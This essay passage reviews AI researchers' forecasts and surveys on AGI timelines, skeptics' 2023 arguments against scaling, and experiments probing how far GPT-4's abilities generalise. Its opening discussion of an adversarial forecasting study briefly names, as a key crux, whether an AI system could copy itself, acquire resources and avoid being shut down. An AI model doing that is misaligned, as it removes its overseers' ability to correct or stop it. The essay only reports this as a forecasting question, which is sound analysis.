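The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 participants who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, made up of experts in the field, gave a 20 percent chance, while the skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. They exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

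Neither group moved far toward the other. One of the best cruxes, or questions whose answers could narrow the disagreement, was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would close about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

Bayes' rule helps to explain why it would close so little of the gap. To go from 0.12 percent to 20 percent, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. It is hard to think of a test result before 2030 that would be that decisive. The disagreement also probably did not result from a few missing facts, since weeks of discussion would then have narrowed it more.

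But the study is poor evidence about how GPT-4 affected people. All the participants could have read about the model or used it before the project began, so their starting estimates already included any immediate reaction. The Forecasting Research Institute also chose people because they disagreed, and 22 people chosen this way tell us little about researchers in general. The main question was also about catastrophe, and people who expect AGI in the same year can disagree about whether it will be dangerous.

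When the participants considered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a very low quality of life, the skeptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Part of their disagreement about this century may therefore be about how quickly AI will transform the world.

### What researchers thought about scaling

The HLMI question does not cover how people will build such machines. In the closest question in the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous ten years with half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, falling computing costs, work on training data, funding and better algorithms. Respondents thought cheaper computing had mattered most, and researchers' effort and better algorithms least. But Grace and colleagues took the small differences as evidence against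 the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also suspected that some people had misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered 0 or 100 percent.

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international scientific society, found that 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents. Two thirds worked mainly in academia, 19 percent were in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only a little over 55 percent answered those about reasoning, so the 76 percent is probably a share of a group smaller than 475.

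Those who answered the questions on reasoning also estimated how much symbolic AI a system would need to reason as well as a human. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logic instead of learned parameters. Almost 62 percent thought at least half of the techniques would have to be symbolic. This is a much stronger claim than doubting that scaling is enough, and it suggests that many respondents came from parts of AI that large language models had displaced. Such researchers know the weaknesses of neural networks well, but they also have a professional interest in alternatives.

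News coverage tended to narrow the finding. AAAI had asked about current AI approaches in general, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models. According to The Decoder, the report's list of shortcomings in existing systems includes weak long-term planning, an inability to keep learning and the lack of a structured memory of past events. Bubeck had found much the same gaps in GPT-4 two years earlier.

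A newer and much smaller poll gave a less one-sided result. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Among the researchers, 52.4 percent thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. The difference does not prove that doubts have faded since the AAAI survey, because Cybernews offered a middle option and used its own definition of AGI.

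### How early dates and doubts about scaling fit together

In December 2024, respondents to AI Impacts' fourth survey predicted an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence than respondents to any of its previous surveys. By March 2025, AAAI had reported that about three quarters of its respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI.

One explanation is that the surveys reached different people. AAAI drew on its own community, while AI Impacts wrote to authors at several conferences, most of them devoted to machine learning. Where people work may also matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical than staff at frontier labs that AI would soon drive explosive growth. But AI Impacts also reached few people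 from those labs, so where respondents work cannot explain much of the contrast between its survey and AAAI's.

The averaging is another possible reason. For example, every researcher might at first give HLMI a 40 percent chance by 2047. If a fifth of them then became convinced that scaling will work and raised their estimate to 90 percent, the average would rise to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. The headline date would then be 2047, even though four researchers in five had not changed their estimates. A minority of believers about as large as the one in AAAI's survey could therefore move the date a long way.

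The simplest explanation is that many researchers expect somebody to find the missing methods soon. The Cybernews poll asked the same people about both timing and method. It found that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66 percent. Since 52.4 percent thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, at least 18 percent of respondents must belong to both groups, provided that everyone answered both questions. Unless some of them contradicted themselves, these researchers expect the breakthrough within five years, as Anna does and Bengio did in 2023.

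However, nobody seems to have asked a broad sample the same question about scaling before and after GPT-4. The 2022 survey of language specialists comes closest, but it had no question about AGI, so comparing it with AAAI's survey cannot show whether belief in scaling grew. In each survey that covered scaling, only a minority clearly thought it would be enough. Surveys did measure a change in timelines, though it can't be attributed to GPT-4 alone.

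### Dates from the 2026 expert panel

*Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute set up and plans to follow for three years. Because the institute questions the same people repeatedly, the panel avoids one weakness of the AI Impacts series. It began too late to measure the effect of GPT-4, but it provides current forecast dates.

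In April and May 2026, the panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI and its superforecasters gave 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. For someone who held both the 2050 and the 80 percent estimates, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) and would reach 50 percent only after 2050.

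These dates are later than the 2042 that AI Impacts obtained for HLMI, even though the panel's definition leaves out most physical work. Differences in wording and sample could easily account for the eight-year gap, since changing "tasks" to "occupations" shifted the date by almost 70 years. The gap therefore doesn't show that experts had become more cautious since December 2024.

The panel's experts have also been too cautious about benchmarks. On a set of hard programming problems, the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This doesn't necessarily mean the experts' AGI forecasts are too cautious, because AGI depends on many abilities the benchmark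 doesn't test.

In 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, at least on software. They thought AI would be able to complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80 percent reliability, by 2028, while the experts said 2030. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had underestimated progress more than the experts had.

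## What skeptics argued in 2023

Surveys have counted the researchers who doubt that scaling is enough to reach AGI but have rarely recorded their reasons. Several well-known skeptics published theirs in the months around GPT-4's release, and most admired the model. Marcus, in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, called it amazing and a failure in the same sentence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought its exam results would be extraordinary in a human. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can’t Reason*, acknowledged a "genuinely impressive improvement" over GPT-3.5. The roboticist Rodney Brooks conceded that large language models were "a little surprising", according to the American television station WTXL.

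The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors came closest to denying that language models were impressive. In an essay published on 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4's release, they called such systems marvels of machine learning but trivial beside the human mind.

The dispute was therefore mostly about what GPT-4's abilities implied. These skeptics thought a model this good was about as likely to appear whether scaling would eventually reach AGI or fail to, so by Bayes' rule its appearance was little evidence for either outcome. Their arguments were reasons to expect scaling to fail.

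### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist. Ten days after GPT-4's release, he presented a mathematical argument against language models at a New York University debate. He then summarised it in a Twitter thread, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes") reproduces. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. LeCun pictured all possible answers as a branching tree in which only some branches are correct. If each token has a probability e of leaving the correct branches, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

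P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and one of 500 tokens has a 0.7 percent chance. Halving e through better training would only about double the length a model can write at a given reliability. LeCun accepted that human feedback might reduce e, but he thought only a model that did not write token by token could avoid the problem.

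The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. Independence fails if mistakes cluster in particular answers. Suppose a model never errs on half of all questions and has a 2 percent chance of error per token on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, but it gets about half of its 500-token answers right instead of 0.7 percent.

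Being able to recover from mistakes makes an even larger difference. In Miranda's alternative, a language model moves between being on track and off track. If it has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 5 percent chance of repairing the mistake, its chance of being on track levels off at about 83 percent (5/6), however long it writes. Miranda proposed testing which curve fits real models, especially when they get feedback on their mistakes from a program such as a proof checker.

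Soon after LeCun made the argument, a commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can produce a wrong answer, notice it and correct it. The probability of error can then fall as the text gets longer, which LeCun's formula rules out.

A defender of LeCun replied that the main problem was imitation, because a model learns from human text and its own mistakes lead it into situations that such text rarely covers. In a chess game, for example, it might write that a queen has been captured when it has not. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model has few examples of how to recover and continues as if the queen were gone. Teaching it to recover would take an enormous collection of its own errors with corrections. The same defender later tried chess with GPT-4, which played more than 20 legal moves before losing track of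 the board. By then the defender had become less convinced that language models were doomed.

LeCun seems to have thought the problem could be fixed. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern*, an attendee's notes from May 2023, records that adding a planner or a chain of thought on top of a language model could solve it. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), he acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption. But in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun repeated the formula and wrote that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign", though he also called the performance of language models amazing.

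### What text leaves out

LeCun also thought that language was the wrong place to learn about the world. Two days after GPT-4's release, LeCun (2023) wrote on Twitter that AI systems ultimately need a grounding in reality and cannot learn merely from language. His Harvard slides put numbers on the difference. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, has received 2 × 10^13 bytes, which a person would need about 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry about 10 bytes a second each:

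16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

By this estimate, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model. But the calculation measures the capacity of the optic nerves, not how much a child learns through them. An hour of looking at a blank wall counts as much as an hour of watching people cook. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data, yet they learn to speak and reason. This is evidence against LeCun's figure but not against the need for grounding, because these children still have hearing, touch and a body.

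Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had a more philosophical objection. In 2020, she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Chalmers (2023) cites their argument in *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, his slides for the New York debate. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never connected the words to the things they refer to.

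GPT-4 could give sensible advice about a bear, but that doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because its training text, unlike the octopus's, contained a great deal about bears. But they also predicted that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose any system that had learned only from form. If models keep passing new tests, the argument becomes about what "understand" means and no longer implies a limit on what scaling can achieve. Shortly before GPT-4 came out, Mitchell and Krakauer, in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, found serious arguments on both sides.

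The claim that text gives a model no knowledge of the physical world now looks too strong, because the text-only version of GPT-4 that put the horn back on Bubeck's unicorn had learned something about how words relate to shapes. A weaker claim, that text is a poor way to learn physical skills, has held up better. LeCun's examples were a ten-year-old who learns to clear the table in one attempt and a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours.

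Adding images to the training data would not have resolved Yann LeCun's objections. He argued that a model that predicts video in full has to predict every detail, including unpredictable ones, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves such details out. He had invented JEPA, so he had a professional stake in the failure of the usual approach.

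### Failures that scaling left in place

Marcus made a more practical complaint. In his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he had named truthfulness and reliability as unsolved problems, and a year later he found both still unsolved. He wrote that GPT-4 was better than its predecessors in degree but not in kind, and that nobody could rely on it to guide a robot or a scientific investigation. Bing's chatbot still invented facts even though it could search the web. He concluded that GPT-4 was not the massive win for the scaling hypothesis that its supporters had forecast.

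OpenAI largely agreed with skeptics about the errors GPT-4 made. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, Brooks quoted the company's warning that GPT-4 made up facts and stuck to its mistakes, often more convincingly than earlier models.

The best-known reply to Marcus, Scott Alexander's *My Bet*, predates GPT-4. It describes a cycle in which Marcus finds simple tasks that a new model fails and says they require true intelligence, a larger model of the same kind then does them, and critics look for slightly harder tasks. Marcus offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in a day with GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

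After the release, a user gave GPT-4 questions that Marcus had used to expose GPT-3's failures, and it answered them correctly. OpenAI might have trained it on such famous examples, but it also answered a couple of reworded versions correctly. Alexander was therefore right that larger models fix particular failures, though Marcus was also right that new ones are easy to find.

Neither observation shows how quickly failures are becoming rarer. Suppose the failure rate on one kind of question falls from 20 percent to 2 percent and then to 0.2 percent. A critic who tries 1,000 questions will still find about two failures in the last model, and can publish them as readily as the first model's 200. To settle the argument, somebody would have to measure the failure rate on new questions that neither side had picked for effect.

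Marcus also objected to OpenAI's secrecy about the model. This is a fair criticism, but the secrecy also weakens his own conclusion, because it makes GPT-4's remaining faults as hard to attribute to scaling as its successes.

Results from later models give some support to each side. Under the numerical definition of AGI that Marcus helped write in 2025, GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 in mathematics but no higher in retrieving stored knowledge, which includes avoiding invented facts.

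### Chomsky on explanation

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) argued that ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Bing's chatbot, "Sydney", can describe and predict but cannot explain. Bing already ran on GPT-4, so the three were unknowingly writing about GPT-4 too. They gave the example of letting go of an apple. A person can predict that it will fall, or describe what happens by saying "The apple falls". Explaining the fall also requires considering what did not happen, as in the claim that the apple would have stayed up but for gravity. They considered this ability to separate the possible from the impossible the mark of real intelligence.

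They gave two reasons why language models lack it. First, a child learns grammar from very little speech, which they attributed to an inborn system that limits the languages people can learn. A language model has no such limit, they wrote, and learns humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Second, a language model relies on surface patterns, so it may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to". "John ate" means that John ate something. By analogy, the model might conclude that John is too stubborn to talk to other people, when the sentence means that other people can't reason with him.

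Both claims are easier to test than most others in the essay. The essay includes a long conversation with ChatGPT about the ethics of making Mars habitable, but does not report asking ChatGPT what the sentence about John means. Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about languages in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on versions altered by rules that no human language seems to follow, and the models learned ordinary English more easily. The models were small and the altered languages were artificial, but the result contradicts the claim that such systems learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

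The central argument is harder to test. A chatbot asked about the apple will mention gravity and say what would happen without it. Chomsky and his co-authors could reply that it is only repeating explanations people have written. But if no answer could count as a real explanation, the argument is about how the model produces its answers and gives no reason to expect a limit on what those answers can be.

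The conversation about Mars is weak evidence for a different reason. ChatGPT listed the arguments on both sides but refused to take a side. Chomsky and colleagues attributed this to a lack of intelligence and likened it to the "banality of evil". But they also wrote that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted it from contributing anything new to controversial discussions, so the refusal may reflect OpenAI's choices and not the limits of the method.

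### What a good performance shows

Brooks wrote his essay in response to GPT-4's release and argued that people were mistaking performance for competence. If a person answers a difficult legal question well, we assume they can also count and would notice if a table were too big for a car. This assumption is usually right because these abilities go together in people, but in language models they often don't. ChatGPT could write witty replies, but in one of Brooks's examples it suggested getting a smaller car so that a table would fit inside.

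He had a similar experience while moving a program he had worked on for more than 30 years to a newer type of Macintosh. He asked ChatGPT about a step that no longer worked, and it gave a clear and complete explanation that was correct for the old machines but wrong for the new ones. An expert who explained it that fluently would probably have known that the new machines worked differently.

Brooks also argued from history. He listed 25 earlier ideas and systems, from the search algorithms of the 1960s to image generators, that had each seemed likely to lead to human-level machines but had not. This record justifies a low starting probability for the next such claim, but it is little help in judging how far GPT-4 should raise that probability. Brooks himself wondered whether he was just "a grumpy old guy" or was matching a pattern.

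He was also more willing than most skeptics to make predictions. He wrote that by 2030 no viable robot would make serious use of such models, and any application that people could rely on would have to be tightly restricted. He expected it to become easier to build software similar to existing software, which it has. He also predicted that no GPT model, however large, would produce original work by itself, and that any originality would come from "some other sort of engine" attached to it.

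In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) replied to Hinton's and Bengio's statements that machines would soon be smarter than people. She gave three reasons why exams and other tests designed for humans may not measure the same thing in machines.

Skeptics argued that GPT-4's training data may have included the questions used to test it. OpenAI had searched the data for exact matches, but this method misses slightly different versions of a question. On one programming benchmark, GPT-4 did much better on problems published before its 2021 training cutoff than on later ones.

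A model that answers one question correctly may also fail a similar one. After a business professor gave ChatGPT an A+ for an exam answer, Mitchell reworded the question to test the same concept, and ChatGPT's reply was incoherent. GPT-4 failed her variation on a physical-reasoning problem that Microsoft's researchers had presented as evidence of general intelligence.

Finally, a test may contain accidental clues to the right answers. One system learned to recognise malignant skin tumours partly from the rulers in the photographs, because images of harmless tumours usually had no ruler. Another did as well as people on a reasoning benchmark by favouring answers containing the word "not", which were more often correct.

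Mitchell drew a narrower conclusion than the other skeptics. She held that the published evidence did not establish that machines were at or near human intelligence, which leaves open the possibility that they were. Her two counterexamples were single questions, so they show that the models could fail but not how often. She recommended the methods that psychologists use with children, who also can't explain how they reached an answer. Researchers would ask many versions of each question and systematically vary the underlying concept. The results could support either side, and they would be better evidence than lists of impressive or embarrassing answers.

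### Altman's two remarks

Some of the doubts about scaling came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which made GPT-4. At an MIT event in April 2023, he said he thought the era of giant models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, took this to mean that ever-larger models were not the future.

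Altman's claim was narrower than the headline, since he was talking only about the number of parameters. The Decoder reports that he compared it to the clock speed of computer chips. Manufacturers once competed to raise clock speed, but phone chips later became far more powerful without anyone caring about it. He wanted to increase what the models could do, whether through smaller models or several working together. Scaling also includes training data and computing power, so a company could follow Altman's advice and still believe that scaling is enough. Cost may also have influenced him. Meyer cites a report that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train.

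Altman's second remark was more directly about AGI. On 1 November 2023 (date from Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way*), a student at Cambridge asked him whether further scaling of language models would lead there. "I think we need another breakthrough," he answered, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. He expected language models to improve a great deal more. He said the missing abilities might emerge if developers pushed the models extremely far, but he did not expect this "within reason." His test was whether a system could discover new physics, and he doubted that training a model to imitate human text would produce one that could.

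The Decoder also reports that Marcus paraphrased Altman's remark as an admission that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that LeCun paraphrased it as an admission that scaling autoregressive models was giving diminishing returns. Both paraphrases are inaccurate, because Altman had just said that there was a long way left to climb. He did say that scaling was unlikely to be enough, but his standard was discovering new physics, which almost no human meets.

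A month later, Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's view that "pretty much" everybody, including Altman and LeCun, agreed that current language models were not a path to superintelligence. Howard overstated the agreement, since Patel published odds that same month that favoured scaling.

### Whether reasoning models count as scaling

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. Earlier models could do this to some extent when asked. OpenAI trained o1 to do it well with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more probable. OpenAI reported that o1's results improved steadily with more of this training and with more computation spent on each answer. Other developers soon built similar models, which account for much of the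 later progress in mathematics and programming.

Reasoning models are a serious problem for LeCun's formula. By that formula, if the chance of an unrecoverable error were 0.1 percent per token, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would reach a correct answer about once in 22,000 attempts. In practice, longer reasoning often improves the answer. The models also get around his objection that a language model performs a fixed number of computational steps between input and output. Each additional token requires another pass through the network, so a model that writes more before answering does more computation. But if the notes from his May 2023 talk are right, LeCun had himself named chain of thought as a possible remedy, and he could regard reasoning models as the fix he had asked for.

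People who call this scaling can point out that the model is still a Transformer that writes one token at a time, and that its results still improve predictably as developers spend more on computing. Reinforcement learning is also decades older than GPT-4, which was itself trained with a form of it based on human feedback. On this view, developers needed more computing power but no new fundamental idea. In December 2023, Patel's imaginary believer had described almost the same procedure as the way around the shortage of text.

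The opposing case is that developers changed what the model learns from. GPT-4 learned mostly by imitating human writing, which LeCun's defender and Altman had both identified as the obstacle. A reasoning model also learns from whether its own attempts succeed or fail, including how to recover from its mistakes. A skeptic could call this the missing ingredient, or Brooks's "other engine". GPT-4.5 supports this reading. OpenAI described it as its largest model when it released it in February 2025, but it did much worse in competition mathematics than o3-mini, a cheaper model trained to reason.

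Both descriptions fit the facts, because the dispute is about what counts as the same method. Progress since 2024 suggests that training larger models to imitate more text was not enough by itself to produce the best current systems. But the same progress supports scaling if the term means applying more computing power to neural networks in any way that works. The case for scaling is hard to refute under this wider definition, since supporters can include almost any successful new technique after the fact. Skeptics, in turn, are tempted to call every technique that works a fundamental change. Bengio's view is a useful check because he said in advance that deliberate reasoning would need something that existing models lacked. Reinforcement learning on reasoning may have supplied part of what was missing, but GPT-5, which had this training, still could not store long-term memories.

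Neither LeCun nor Marcus has changed his position because of reasoning models. In September 2025 LeCun told a New York University seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and recommended JEPA instead, PPC Land reports. A year later he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy (September 2026). In their 2026 reply to the *Nature* essay, Marcus and two co-authors denied that language models had reached general intelligence. LeCun and Marcus disagree about the remedy. LeCun expects a different kind of neural network, trained largely on video, to succeed where language models fail, whereas Marcus doubts that any neural network can generalise reliably.

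## Experiments on how general GPT-4's abilities were

The failures Marcus found in GPT-4 and the successes its admirers found did not show how far its abilities extended beyond familiar questions. During 2023, several research groups tried to measure this with controlled tests. In most of them, researchers picked a skill GPT-4 seemed to have and changed the details of the task so that the model could not answer from remembered text, but kept the reasoning the same. A model that has learned the general skill should score about the same on both versions of the task, while one that relies partly on memory should do worse on the altered version. The size of the drop roughly indicates how much the model relies on memory.

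GPT-4's exam scores came without any such comparison, which makes them harder to interpret.

### What the exam scores measured

The claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam depends on which candidates it is compared with. OpenAI gave no source for the figure, and the exam's organisers do not publish percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the 90th-percentile figure roughly matches a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On a July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

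Martínez also compared GPT-4 with first-time candidates alone. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve around a mean of 287.6 points. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, so GPT-4's score of 298 was

(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.3

standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile. About 31 percent of these candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. Among the rest, GPT-4 is at (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or the 45th percentile. (The paper's abstract says 48th, but its results section agrees with this calculation.)

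GPT-4 did much worse on the essays, which count for half the marks. It scored at the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 15th percentile of those who passed. Even these figures are uncertain, because the lawyers who marked the essays do not report using an official marking scheme. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers from Maryland, and it is unclear what marks those answers had received.

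Martínez replicated GPT-4's multiple-choice result, getting 75.6 percent in 50 new trials. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* had reported 75 percent, against a human average of 68. The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He had first posted the analysis in May 2023, when the higher percentile was already famous. If he is right, GPT-4 was close to an average new lawyer on this exam, not an outstanding one. But he put GPT-3.5 at only the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement was still very large.

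GPT-4's results on programming problems showed clearer signs of memorisation. The engineer Horace He tested it on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. It solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of 10 recent ones. If the 10 it solved had been a random selection from the 20, the chance of getting exactly the 10 older ones would have been 1 in 184,756.

A further check makes it unlikely that the recent problems were harder. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe testing GPT-4 on easy problems from different dates in 2021. It regularly solved those from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. Its training data ended that month, and contest problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also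 produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

This does not undermine OpenAI's Codeforces result, because the company used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very badly. The bar exam test also seems to have used fresh questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected more broadly that even new bar exam questions resemble old ones more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so a model that has seen thousands of old questions can answer a new one with shallower reasoning than a person needs. Their argument shows how a high score could mislead, but not by how much. They recommended studying professionals who use the model in their jobs.

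### Abstract puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. It consists of puzzles that require almost no prior knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as removing the topmost shape, and then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembered text is of little use.

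Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, introduced an easier set of 480 puzzles, with 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as top and bottom or inside and outside. Repeating each concept in different puzzles tests whether a solver can apply it in more than one setting. People solved 91 percent of the puzzles. GPT-4, which received the grids as rows of numbers, solved 19 or 25 percent, depending on a setting that controls how random its answers are.

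The instructions in that test were very brief. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, repeated it with fuller instructions and a solved example. GPT-4 had three guesses at each puzzle, as people did, and its score rose to 33 percent. It did worst on puzzles about picking out objects, solving 13 percent of them, while people solved 86 percent. The researchers also tried 48 very simple puzzles, which the original study had used to check that people were paying attention. GPT-4 solved at most 69 percent of these, and people solved 95 percent.

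A program written specially for ARC solved 52 percent of the 480 puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten grid operations, and it could do nothing else. A high score would therefore not have shown that GPT-4 was generally intelligent, though its low score is good evidence of a gap in its abilities.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

ARC puzzles are unlike most of what people ask a language model to do. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed one rule in each of 11 more familiar tasks. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 45 + 36 is 81. In base 9, adding 5 and 6 gives eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so the last digit is 2 and the 1 carries. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, and the answer is 82. The procedure is the same in both bases, but training text contains far more base-10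 sums.

On 1,000 such sums, GPT-4 was right 98.2 percent of the time in base 10 and 38.6 percent in base 9. It might have misunderstood the instruction to use base 9, so the researchers also asked it which number comes after a given number in that base. It answered 90 percent correctly, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of the drop.

The table gives the results for six of the tasks when the researchers asked GPT-4 to think step by step.

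| Task | Altered rule | Ordinary version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule changes | 100% | 61% |
| Drawing an object by writing code | Upside down | 86% | 51% |
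| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |

The chess result is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In most of the other tasks, GPT-4 did much better than chance even under the altered rules, so some of what it had learned carried over. Models that did well on the ordinary version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in a model.

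The drawing task is relevant to Bubeck's view that GPT-4's unicorn drawing was a sign of understanding. GPT-4 drew most objects recognisably when they were upright. When asked to draw the same objects upside down or on their sides, it often drew them upright anyway or produced simpler, worse versions. The unicorn was one of the objects it struggled with. Someone who understands how a unicorn's parts fit together should be able to draw it upside down, though perhaps not quickly in code.

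GPT-4's accuracy seems to depend more on how common a rule is than on how close it is to the usual one. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, but programmers use base 8 and hardly anyone uses base 9. When GPT-4 wasn't told to think step by step, it got 82 percent of the sums right in base 8 and 23 percent in base 9.

Stronger models were not always more adaptable. In one task, the models had to give coordinates for objects described by compass directions. GPT-4 scored 98 percent with an ordinary map and 9 percent when Wu and colleagues rotated the map 180 degrees. Google's PaLM 2 rose from 84 to 91 percent after the same rotation. The researchers suggested that the two models had seen different training data, since some programming libraries flip the vertical axis.

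### Ciphers and improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to predict GPT-4's failures from how OpenAI had trained it. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text. It should also do better when the right answer looks like ordinary text, even on tasks where a fixed procedure determines the answer and its probability is irrelevant.

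One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 8, B becomes J, u becomes c (wrapping from z back to a) and t becomes b, so "But" becomes "Jcb". Decoding moves each letter back eight places. The researchers told GPT-4 the size of the shift and showed it an example. It correctly decoded "But this time, there may also be another reason" when the shift was 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 8, it answered "Say what you, think and then be silent."

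That answer is fluent English but has almost nothing to do with the input. Even the first word is wrong, because "Jcb" cannot decode to "Say" with a shift of 8. A person who can move letters back 13 places can also move them back 8, and would probably find it easier. But a shift of 8 is rare, while people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

The pattern held across 100 sentences at each shift. GPT-4 correctly decoded 82 percent with a shift of 1, 2 percent with a shift of 2, and 76 percent with a shift of 3, the shift Julius Caesar made famous. The only other shift at which it decoded at least half was 13.

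McCoy and colleagues then kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences but only 13 percent of sentences whose words had been shuffled into an improbable order. When a sentence included the phrase "building a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own".

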